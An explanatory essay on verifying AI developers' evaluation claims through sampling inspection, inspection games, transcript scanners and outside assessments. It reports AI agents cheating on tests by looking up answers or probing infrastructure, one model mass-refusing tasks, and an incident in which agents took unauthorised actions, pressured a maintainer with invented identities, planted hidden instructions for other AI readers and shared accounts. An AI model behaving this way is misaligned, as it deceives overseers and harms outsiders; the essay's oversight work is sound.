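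Laboratory work is slow, but inspectors don't need much of it, because an operator who takes less from each can has to tamper with more cans to divert the same total. These samples give a 90% detection probability in the store with 0.5 kg per can.

| Share taken from each can | Cans affected | Sample | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 54 | Radiation check |
| 25% | 64 | 15 | Measurement on site |
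| 5% | 320 | 3 | Laboratory analysis |

The samples can overlap. Inspectors can draw 54 cans, send material from three of them to the laboratory, measure 12 more on site and give the other 39 a radiation check. The IAEA calls this a nested plan. The calculation assumes that each method always detects the kind of defect it is meant to find. If a method sometimes misses that defect, the detection probability is lower, as it is when readers make errors.

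Treating transcripts the same way, with a quick reading for most and an expert panel for a few, could work for checking a reported average. To raise the average by the same amount, a developer that inflates scores by a quarter of a point has to alter four times as many as one that inflates them by a full point. The method doesn't work for a failure rate, because a subtle piece of sabotage that a grader passed adds as much to the true rate as a blatant one. Since 1,001 subtle failures would make the claim about the example archive false, the inspector needs readers who can recognise them for all 5,990 transcripts.

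Small falsifications spread across many items are also easier to detect when the items are tested together. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues explain in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* that the IAEA's sampling plans assume a separate test of each item, with an alarm if the declared and measured amounts differ by more than a threshold. They study the effect of adding a test of the overall difference across a stratum (a group of similar items), which is better at detecting these small falsifications, known as bias defects.

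Suppose that transcripts get safety scores out of 100, that the differences between honest graders' scores and readers' scores average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the inspector investigates any score more than 15 points above the reader's. A developer that added 5 points to every score would have a 63% chance of getting through a sample of 20 transcripts without an alarm. But the average difference in that sample would be about 5 points, with a standard error of 1.1, so the inspector would almost certainly notice it. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the readers share, however. If the readers were all 5 points too strict, an honest developer would appear to have inflated its scores by 5 points. Readers therefore need practice transcripts with agreed scores, just as nuclear inspectors need reference materials of known content to calibrate their instruments.

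At plants that process powders and liquids, the books never balance exactly, because some material sticks to pipes or goes into waste and every measurement has some error. The difference between the book inventory and the measured inventory is called material unaccounted for. An operator can try to hide a theft in this difference, or exaggerate the waste to make the books balance. A developer could similarly hide failures by labeling them as crashed runs. The inspector should therefore sample crashed runs as a separate stratum, which takes little work. If a developer set aside 20,000 runs as crashes and 1,000 of them were really failures, a random sample of about 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

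### Inspection games

A random sample of a single stratum gives the same protection wherever the defects are in it. But an inspector with several strata and limited time must decide how much to check in each, and a cheat who knows the plan can adapt to it. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, formulated this problem as a game at the research organisation RAND, starting from the possibility that the inspected side might tamper with the population to make detection less likely. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, trace the early work to plans for a nuclear test ban. After 1968, the new Non-Proliferation Treaty shifted attention to accounting for nuclear material and the errors in measuring it.

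In an inspection game, an inspector can check only part of what another player does, and that player may gain by breaking the rules. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish such games from quality control, where nobody arranges the defects to evade detection.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses public transport in Munich as an example. A passenger who thinks only about money will dodge the fare if the expected fine is smaller than the fare. Inspectors should therefore check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fine of 20 times the fare, that is 5%. In the model, the fines just cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that actual fines covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away.

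Suppose an inspector has time to check only one of two test suites, A and B, and that a check always exposes falsified scores. The developer would gain 3 units by falsifying A, perhaps because customers care about that result, and 1 by falsifying B. It would lose 6 if caught, and would neither gain nor lose by being honest. If the inspector checks A with probability *p*, the developer's expected payoffs are as follows.

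| Developer's choice | Inspector checks A | Inspector checks B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify A | −6 | +3 | 3 − 9*p* |
| Falsify B | +1 | −6 | 7*p* − 6 |

If the inspector always checked A, the more tempting suite, the developer could falsify B and gain 1. The best plan makes falsifying either suite equally bad for the developer. Setting 3 − 9*p* equal to 7*p* − 6 gives *p* = 9/16, and the developer then loses about 2.1 on average whichever suite it falsifies. Falsifying both would be worse, because the inspector would always catch one. The inspector can carry out this plan by drawing a random whole number from 1 to 16 and checking A if it is 9 or lower.

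If the penalty for getting caught is only 1, the developer's average gains from cheating become 3 − 4*p* and 2*p* − 1. These are equal at *p* = 2/3, which is the inspector's best mix, but the developer still gains 1/3 on average. For this pair of suites, no mix can deter the developer unless the penalty is more than about 1.73.

The same reasoning extends to more suites. To make falsifying a suite unprofitable, the inspector must detect it with a probability greater than

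gain / (gain + penalty)

With a penalty of 6, the required probability of a check is 1/3 for suite A and 1/7 for suite B. These add up to less than 1, so one check is enough. With a penalty of 1, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/2, which add up to more than one check can provide. Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013) give an efficient method for solving such games with many sites and different amounts of inspection effort.

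Suppose one suite in the example archive is worth 3 to falsify, the other 39 are worth 1 each, and the penalty is 6. The detection probabilities needed for deterrence then add up to 5.9. If checking a suite means reading 5,650 of its transcripts, which has a 95% chance of exposing a discrepancy rate of one in 2,000, the inspector would have to check seven randomly chosen suites, or about 39,600 transcripts, with the suite worth 3 more likely to be chosen. Reading about 308 transcripts from each ordinary suite and 805 from the suite worth 3 would provide the same deterrence with only 12,800 transcripts.

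*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* gives the general rule for dividing inspection effort between two parties. If each extra hour adds less to the chance of detection than the hour before, the inspector should spread the effort over both. Reading a random sample of transcripts fits this case, because the first transcripts add the most to the chance of detection. If the first hours achieve little and later ones much more, the inspector should concentrate on one party chosen at random. This might apply to an evaluation suite whose results the inspector can understand only after spending weeks rebuilding the test environment.

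### Keeping the timing secret

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's original game, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods and the other player can count the visits. Suppose an inspector can check only one of a developer's next two model releases. The developer gains 1 from a successful false claim and loses 6 if caught.

If the developer can see whether the inspector checked the first release, it can wait to decide whether to cheat. If the inspector has used the only check, the developer can safely falsify the second release. Otherwise, it knows the second release will be checked and stays honest. The inspector's best plan is to check the first release with a probability of only 1/8, and the developer can still gain 1/8 on average. A higher penalty would reduce that gain but never remove it, because cheating carries no risk once the check has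 been used.

If the inspector instead tosses a coin to choose which release to inspect, and the developer doesn't learn the result until both releases are out, the developer loses 2.5 on average by falsifying the records for either one. An inspectorate should therefore avoid revealing that it has spent its budget for the year.

The IAEA makes some routine inspections without notice, and others at short notice on random dates. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator sends its operating data to the agency through a "mailbox" in near real time, so it has committed itself to the figures before it learns that inspectors are coming. A developer would do the same by handing over hashes of its transcripts before the inspector draws a random sample. The agency also inspects some plants simultaneously, so that one can't lend material to another and have it counted twice. A developer could similarly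 put the same clean transcripts in two suites, though a computer would easily find the copies.

An inspector can publish the odds of inspection while keeping the selection secret. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, considered an inspector who can announce the probabilities in advance. The other player can't respond with an open threat to break the rules, because it has already promised to obey them. Inspections can produce false alarms, so an inspector who expected everyone to be honest would see only drawbacks in inspecting and might stop, which would make cheating worthwhile again. A binding announcement prevents the inspector from stopping. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party then complies even if false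 alarms are possible. A regulator could publish the odds for each suite in a rule that it can't quietly abandon when money is short, and leave only the selection to chance.

### Penalties instead of larger samples

A higher penalty lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence, so a regulator that raises the penalty can inspect a smaller sample. The table shows this for a developer that would have to hide 1,000 failures in the example archive.

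| Penalty | Detection probability needed | Transcripts to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1/19 of the gain | 95% | 5,990 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 1,386 |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 211 |
| 19 times the gain | 5% | 103 |

The saving is large, but a penalty can deter a developer only from something it knows it is doing. If a faulty grader passed 1,000 failures and nobody at the company noticed, a sample of 103 would have a 5% chance of including one, however large the fine. A clean sample of 103 would also provide almost no evidence about the claimed failure rate, so anyone who believed the claim because of it would be relying on a theory about the developer's incentives. An inspector who wants evidence about the scores still has to read 5,990 transcripts. Penalties are more useful for backing up claims that a sample can't check, such as the developer's assurance that it ran no tests outside the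 log.

A very high penalty may also be hard to impose. The inspector will usually find only one or two wrong scores, which don't prove intent, and a regulator may hesitate to fine a company heavily for what could be a grading mistake. If developers expect that hesitation, the calculation has to use a much smaller penalty than the one in the law.

### Unknown payoffs and false alarms

Nobody can measure the 3, the 1 and the 6 in the two-suite example. A false safety result might help a developer release a model earlier or win a contract, but outsiders would be guessing at the value, and what the developer would lose if caught depends partly on customers and courts. Akira Okada writes in the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book that if the aim is only to detect a violation as early as possible, the best plan in the book's models depends on technical quantities such as detection probabilities.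 Working out whether an inspection will deter anyone also requires what Okada calls "political parameters", meaning the value each side places on the possible outcomes.

Rough estimates of what the developer gains from falsification may be good enough when the penalty is high. With a penalty of 6, checking suite A with probability 9/16 deters the developer as long as falsifying A is worth less than 7.7 and falsifying B is worth less than 4.7. The original estimates were 3 and 1, so the developer would still be deterred if both true values were two and a half times as high. If the penalty might be as low as 1, the inspector should plan to detect falsification and not count on deterring it.

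Officials and political scientists have often objected that these models treat a state that signed a treaty as a potential cheat. Avenhaus replies that you can't show honesty is a player's best choice without comparing it with the alternatives. Making the same comparison for an AI developer does not accuse it of cheating, but a false alarm can easily turn into an accusation.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that expects punishment either way has less reason to be honest. Suppose readers wrongly flag one good transcript in a thousand, and the regulator imposes the full penalty after any flag. With a sample of 5,990 transcripts, an honest developer would have a 99.8% chance of being penalised, so honesty would barely reduce its risk of a penalty.

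The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm at a low value such as 1%. To match that over 5,990 transcripts, an inspector could wrongly confirm a flag on only about one good transcript in 600,000. Requiring two independent readers to agree would be accurate enough if each wrongly flagged one good transcript in a thousand. But two people reading the same ambiguous answer may well make the same mistake, so the developer should have a chance to contest a flag before the regulator treats it as a falsification. The IAEA also investigates significant differences before drawing conclusions, and it has a separate sampling plan for following up defects.

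## Reviews of AI agent transcripts by government institutes and researchers

Since 2025, government institutes and university researchers have searched thousands of AI transcripts for problems that the scores didn't show. Their reviews give some idea of how common such problems are, whether they cluster, and how often reviewers miss them. An inspector needs all three to choose a sample size.

### Cheating in coding and cybersecurity tests

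In December 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a review of cheating in its own agent evaluations. An agent cheats when it passes a test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. In one test, SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real bugs in public software, but newer versions of the software already contain the repairs. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install software, and in 2 of 498 runs OpenAI's o3 used it to look up the newer code and passed. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have worked as a real repair.

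In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each transcript along with marking instructions and the intended solution, and rated their confidence in each kind of cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI counted an average rating of 5 or more as a detection. People confirmed every reported case of successful cheating, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others.

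An inspector who read a random 50 of o3's 498 transcripts would have had a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two lookups. The inspector would have had to read 387 transcripts, or 78% of them, for a 95% chance. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* likewise warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent cheating. Missing the lookups would matter little for a claim about o3's score, which the two undeserved passes raised by only 0.4 percentage points, but it would matter for a claim that o3 never looks up answers, which they would disprove.

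UK AISI found much higher rates in July 2026, when it counted every attempt to cheat, including failed ones. In its cybersecurity tests, an agent must find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system within set rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how a language model searched the transcripts for actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task, such as looking for solutions online or attacking the testing software. Each of the five models made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Even at the lowest rate, a random sample of 37 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one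 attempt.

These rates are minimums, because the scanner may have missed some attempts. Perhaps only a few of the attempts affected a score. UK AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. When asked, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them could not replace reading the transcripts.

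Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test settings. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and gave them a web search tool. With no instruction against cheating, 78 of 210 passes (37%) came from runs in which the agent looked for published solutions or probed the test's infrastructure. With a stern warning that listed the forbidden actions, the figure was 11 of 185 (6%). Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of transcripts.

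Different definitions of cheating explain part of the gap. An agent that has a search tool and no rule against using it may reasonably treat searching as allowed. Still, the gap shows that it is risky to plan a sample around someone else's rate. A sample of seven transcripts has at least a 95% chance of including a case of cheating if the rate is 37%, but only a 2% chance if the rate is 0.3%.

### Refusals, leaked answers and faulty tasks

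Transcript reviews can also find problems unrelated to cheating. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises a study of 6,390 transcripts, in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. According to the full account, AISI read failed runs from ten tasks, then used keyword searches and a scanner to check for the same patterns. One model had refused to work in about 30% of its attempts, often by entering an apology into the answer submission tool hundreds of times. Those attempts counted as failures, so the model's score was a poor measure of whether it could do the tasks. The researchers wanted future reviews to choose transcripts in a way that lets reviewers calculate a statistical bound on how common each problem is.

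For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine tests. They used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the tests and found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer online. They also searched transcripts from a fourth test, an airline customer-service exercise called τ-Bench Airline, and found that one of the agent programs supplied with the test included real test questions among its worked examples. They had already finished those runs and had to discard them. People checked a sample of the transcripts that the language models had flagged, which measures false alarms but not cases the models missed.

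Kirgis and colleagues later examined τ-Bench Airline itself. They started with tasks that nearly every model failed, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions, answers that contradicted the airline's policy, and database errors. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that a model solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models. This implies that the models had reliably solved fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. Starting with failures is a good way to find scores that are too low, but it would probably miss tasks with lenient graders, which are more worrying when a developer claims a low failure rate.

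The table shows how many randomly chosen items an inspector would need to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one example, if the same rates applied in a very large archive.

| Problem | Share affected | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 looking up newer code (CAISI) | 0.4% of runs | 745 |
| Claude Mythos Preview trying to cheat (UK AISI) | 7.8% of runs | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 trying to cheat (UK AISI) | 14.1% of runs | 20 |
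| One model refusing to work (UK AISI) | 30% of runs | 9 |
| Cheated passes with no rule against it (Kouremetis and colleagues) | 37% of passes | 7 |
| Faulty tasks (Kirgis and colleagues) | 50% of tasks | 5 |

An inspector could find most of these in an afternoon or two. The hidden failures in the example archive, at one in 2,000, are about eight times rarer than o3's lookups.

### Failures that come in clusters

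Real failures are often connected, though the table treats each run as a separate draw. UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes hacking exercises in which seven models made 122 runs on simulated networks, with open internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, most of them in one sustained line of activity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

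The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs (9 of Mythos 5's 43, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the other models' 44), so counting them as independent events would be misleading. The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

A random sample of 20 of the 122 runs would have had an 85% chance of including at least one of the ten affected runs, but only a 16% chance of including the one in which the agent submitted the malicious code. UK AISI discovered the incident when its security staff noticed unusual network traffic, and the institute then reviewed every run.

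Failures also cluster by task, because a grader that accepts a shortcut once will probably accept it every time. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw, particular tasks had loopholes that several models found. GPT-4o, for example, knocked a server offline by sending it endless random data instead of exploiting the flaw.

An inspector may want to sample whole tasks, because a reader who has understood a task can get through all the attempts at it quickly. Clustering matters a great deal in such a sample, but makes no difference if the inspector draws individual transcripts at random from the whole archive.

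Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is the number of clustered observations that provide as much information as one independent observation. If the inspector reads *m* attempts at each task, and the scores of any two attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The formula follows from the variance of an average. The average of *m* independent attempts has a variance equal to that of one attempt divided by *m*. If the attempts are correlated, each shares some of its variation with the *m* − 1 others, so the result is multiplied by the design effect.

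Suppose each suite in the example archive has 2,500 tasks with 20 attempts each, and the correlation between discrepancies in attempts at the same task is 0.5. If discrepancies are rare and one attempt has a wrong score, any other attempt at the same task has about a 50% chance of having one too. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. Reading all 20 attempts at 300 tasks would therefore mean reading 6,000 transcripts for an estimate only about as precise as one from 571 independently chosen transcripts.

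The effect on detection depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. If 1,000 hidden failures occurred in 1,000 different tasks, an inspector who sampled whole tasks would need about 6,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the same number of failures came from 50 tasks that failed on all 20 attempts, the inspector would need more than 115,000.

Reading two attempts per task instead of one can save a little time. If a reader needs 20 minutes to understand a task and five minutes for each attempt, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, reading two per task takes 10% less time than reading one for the same precision. Reading all 20 takes two and a half times as long as reading one, again for the same precision. But once a reader finds a discrepancy caused by a loophole, the other attempts at that task are the obvious ones to read next, as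 checks outside the random sample.

Clustering also limits how much even a complete set of transcripts can show about new tasks. In UK AISI's study, each model made 710 attempts, ten at each of 71 tasks. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, those 710 attempts would predict how often a model would refuse a new task of the same kind only about as precisely as 129 attempts at different tasks.

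### How often readers miss failures

All these sample sizes apply only if readers recognise every failure. If they miss some, the required sample grows in proportion to 1/sensitivity, where sensitivity is the share of failures they catch.

A scanner's sensitivity varies greatly with the kind of failure. Dubois and colleagues tested a scanner on 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled for refusals. It scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when a scanner misses cases or raises false alarms. But refusals are easy to recognise because they are usually explicit in the transcript.

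Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred transcripts by hand and found that their AI reader missed more cheating in those with over 100 messages. An agent might not search the file system for the answer until step 200, for example. The researchers added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious commands, and had people resolve the remaining disagreements. Most of the transcripts in UK AISI's study had between 100 and 800 messages, so an inspector who tested readers only on short examples would probably overestimate their sensitivity.

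AI readers also have trouble noticing missing information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. They then tested whether AI judges gave the flawed copy a lower rating, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

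New wording, voting among judges and automatic improvement of the instructions didn't solve the problem. It helped to have the AI list the facts in the consultation first and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. An inspector whose readers caught only 36.9% of hidden failures would need about 16,200 transcripts.

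These were medical notes, and AI readers may do better or worse on agent transcripts. Similar omissions do occur there, for instance when an agent leaves a failed test out of its final report. An inspector could give the AI reader a list of every command that returned an error and ask whether the report mentions each one.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. But there is little evidence on how often people miss failures in long agent transcripts, and reviewers usually treat the human verdict as correct.

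An inspector can measure the readers' sensitivity by mixing transcripts with known failures among the ordinary ones. If readers catch 54 of 60 planted failures, the best estimate is 90%, but the true figure could be as low as 81%. Cautiously planning for 81% brings the sample to about 7,400. There is an added 5% risk that the true sensitivity is even lower, so the combined risk of missing every failure could approach 10%. The planted failures have to be as subtle as real ones, or the test will overstate the readers' sensitivity.

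Readers may also agree that something is wrong but disagree about how serious it is. Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading the importance of medical details without instructions had barely more agreement than chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair, grading a larger set with written definitions of each grade, reached 0.66.

### False alarms

A scanner can check all two million transcripts, which removes sampling risk. But when failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

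Suppose the example archive contains 1,000 hidden failures, and the scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of good transcripts. It would flag 900 real failures and about 20,000 good transcripts, so only 4% of the flags would be correct. One person would need almost two working years to check every flag at ten minutes each. At the 6.2% false-alarm rate from the medical study, the scanner would wrongly flag about 124,000 good transcripts.

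False alarms often come from missing context. In a hacking test, a command that reads the hidden string may be cheating or the intended solution. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable when they had the intended solution, and clearer rules in the instructions to the tested model also reduced false alarms. CAISI recommends starting with an "overzealous" scanner and narrowing it after people check what it flags, because people can correct false alarms later but not misses. That works for a few hundred runs, but for two million transcripts the inspector needs a much lower false-alarm rate or many more staff.

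### Correcting a scanner's count

If people can't check every flag, an inspector can correct the total for the scanner's known error rates. Let *s* be the scanner's sensitivity, *f* its false-alarm rate and *q* the share of transcripts it flags. The flags consist of the failures it catches and the good transcripts it wrongly flags, so *q* = *s* × rate + *f* × (1 − rate). Solving for the true failure rate gives

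rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This correction works well for common failures. If a scanner with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 24% of a suite, the corrected failure rate is 22.4%. If the false-alarm rate is really 6%, the corrected rate falls only to 21.4%.

The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose the scanner flags 1.04% of the recorded passes in the example archive. If the false-alarm rate *f* is 1%, the corrected rate of hidden failures is about 0.045%, just under the tolerable 0.05%. But if *f* is 0.9%, the corrected rate is 0.16%, and if *f* is 1.04%, the corrected rate is zero. The inspector would need to measure *f* extremely precisely, which requires people to read a huge number of good transcripts.

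In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) worked out when this kind of correction needs fewer human labels than having people score a random sample without an AI judge. They compared the two methods at equal precision, using multiple-choice tests with known answers. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs per test. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs on a text-only test and in none on a test with images.

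An accurate judge may still not be useful for this purpose. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions on the text test correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been 80.5% accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as ignoring it. The best pair cut the number of labels by about 31%. The comparison also overstates the judges' benefit, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure their error rates.

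The same formula gives a far worse result for the scanner in the example archive. To estimate a hidden-failure rate of one in 2,000, an inspector who corrected for the scanner's 90% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate would need about 25 times as many human readings as one who ignored the scanner.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more flexible method doesn't require separate error rates. In prediction-powered inference, the AI scores every transcript and people score a random sample of the same transcripts. The estimate is

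rate = average AI score for all transcripts + average of (human score − AI score) in the sample

The second term corrects the AI's average error, so the result is right on average even if the AI's scores are poor, provided the sample is random and the human scores are correct. The quality of the AI's scores affects only the result's precision. If the AI usually agrees with people, the differences vary little and a small sample is enough.

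Suppose 20% of the runs in a suite fail, and the inspector wants to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point. Without an AI reader, people would have to read 1,600 transcripts. With an AI reader that disagrees with them on 5% of transcripts, equally often in each direction, they would have to read only 500.

When failures are rare, the AI's mistakes can add more variation than its scores remove. If one transcript in 2,000 contains a hidden failure and the AI wrongly flags 1% of the others, this method would need about 20 times as many human readings as ignoring the AI. Later versions give the AI's scores less weight when they don't help, but Choi and colleagues cite studies showing that choosing the weight from a small sample adds its own uncertainty.

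The comparison method from election audits works on the same principle. The developer's grader has already scored every transcript, and the inspector uses a random sample to measure how far those scores differ from human ones. If the grader is good, nearly all the differences are zero. Another AI reader helps only if it catches errors that the grader missed and raises few false alarms.

### Which transcripts people should check

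*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports an experiment in which sending people the transcripts on which several AI judges disagreed was markedly worse than choosing at random. A better rule used earlier human scores to estimate which kinds of item people's scores varied on most, and sent people more of those. It needed 10.4% fewer human labels than choosing uniformly at random to produce a confidence sequence of the same width.

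Sampling by group can also make an estimate less accurate than a plain random sample if the inspector allocates readers badly among the groups. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they divided the labels equally among the groups. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

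*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses an AI judge's confidence to decide which responses people review, so that no more than a chosen fraction of the unsafe responses escape review. People had rated 21% and 30% of the responses unsafe in the two datasets it used. If one transcript in 2,000 in an archive is a hidden failure, a random sample of 6,000 would contain about three failures, far too few to learn how confident the judge tends to be about them.

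A scanner is therefore better at finding rare failures than at setting an upper limit on how many remain. CAISI's tool examined all 498 runs and found o3's two lookups, which a person reviewing a sample of 50 would probably have missed. But as with auditors' software, people still have to sample the transcripts that the scanner doesn't flag.

### Shared blind spots

That human sample matters even more when the scanner resembles the tested model. Dubois and colleagues note that AI graders sometimes give higher scores to answers from models similar to themselves. If a model fails to detect that code is dangerous, another version of it may approve the code for the same reason.

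An inspector can easily miss such a weakness when validating the scanner. Suppose 1,000 hidden failures in the example archive are all of a kind the scanner never flags. If the inspector validates the scanner on 400 randomly chosen transcripts, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains a hidden failure. The scanner could then agree with human reviewers on all 400 transcripts and still miss all 1,000 failures.

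Using scanners from several developers helps only if their weaknesses differ, and sometimes they don't. Voting didn't fix the omission problem in the medical study, probably because the judges tended to miss the same things. An inspector should therefore measure how well the scanners perform together on known failures of each kind.

The tested model may also influence the scanner, because it wrote much of the text the scanner reads. During the UK AISI incident, an agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to follow them. A transcript could contain a similar instruction for the scanner to report that nothing was wrong. The scanner's developers can try to make it ignore such instructions, but the inspector should include some in the validation test.

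Human readers protect against these weaknesses only if they work independently. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the scanner's verdict from raters. Someone who reads an AI-written summary instead of the transcript will miss whatever the summary leaves out, and AI judges are poor at catching omissions. If the scanner can't detect a kind of failure, people still have to read the 5,990 transcripts to check for it.

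## Outside assessments of frontier AI developers in 2026

The government institutes and university researchers mostly read transcripts of tests they had run. An outsider needs a developer's records to check its figures. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies and see some of those records.

To check a summary claim by sampling, an assessor needs a complete list of runs and the freedom to choose records from it at random. If the list is incomplete, the omitted runs stay hidden. The assessor also needs to be able to read the chosen records in full and publish the result even if the developer objects.

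Until recently, outside assessors usually tested the model themselves instead of checking the developer's records. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could see the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). An assessor with this access can read every transcript of its own tests, but those transcripts can't show whether the developer correctly graded the tests it ran. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

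### METR at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

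Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

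Anthropic's reason is plausible for a study of research speed, because the evidence might show competitors which methods work. The result of a sampling inspection would be easier to release, because competitors would learn nothing useful from a report that an assessor read 5,990 randomly chosen transcripts and found two wrong scores. But a developer with the right to redact any non-public information could remove those numbers, so before the inspection starts, the contract should guarantee that they will be published.

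METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

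An inspector could read any number of transcripts without finding a problem like this, because every individual score could be correct. A developer can truthfully describe a failure rate of 0.01% or 0.0999% as "below 0.1%", though only the first leaves much room for error. The inspector should therefore ask for the estimate and its range as well as the limit the developer says it has met.

METR found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report's summary of a survey about how staff used Anthropic's model counted one missing response as negative. METR (2026) also criticised the survey's small sample and wording. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had based much of the report on internal evidence, only some of which METR had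 seen.

The time METR spent at Anthropic would have been enough for a sampling inspection. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks have about 1,100 hours, enough to read 6,600 transcripts at ten minutes each, slightly more than the 5,990 needed to check the claim about the example archive. But METR was answering a different question, and the internal data it reviewed were largely totals and trends. To check the benchmark scores behind its estimate, it would also have needed the transcripts that produced them.

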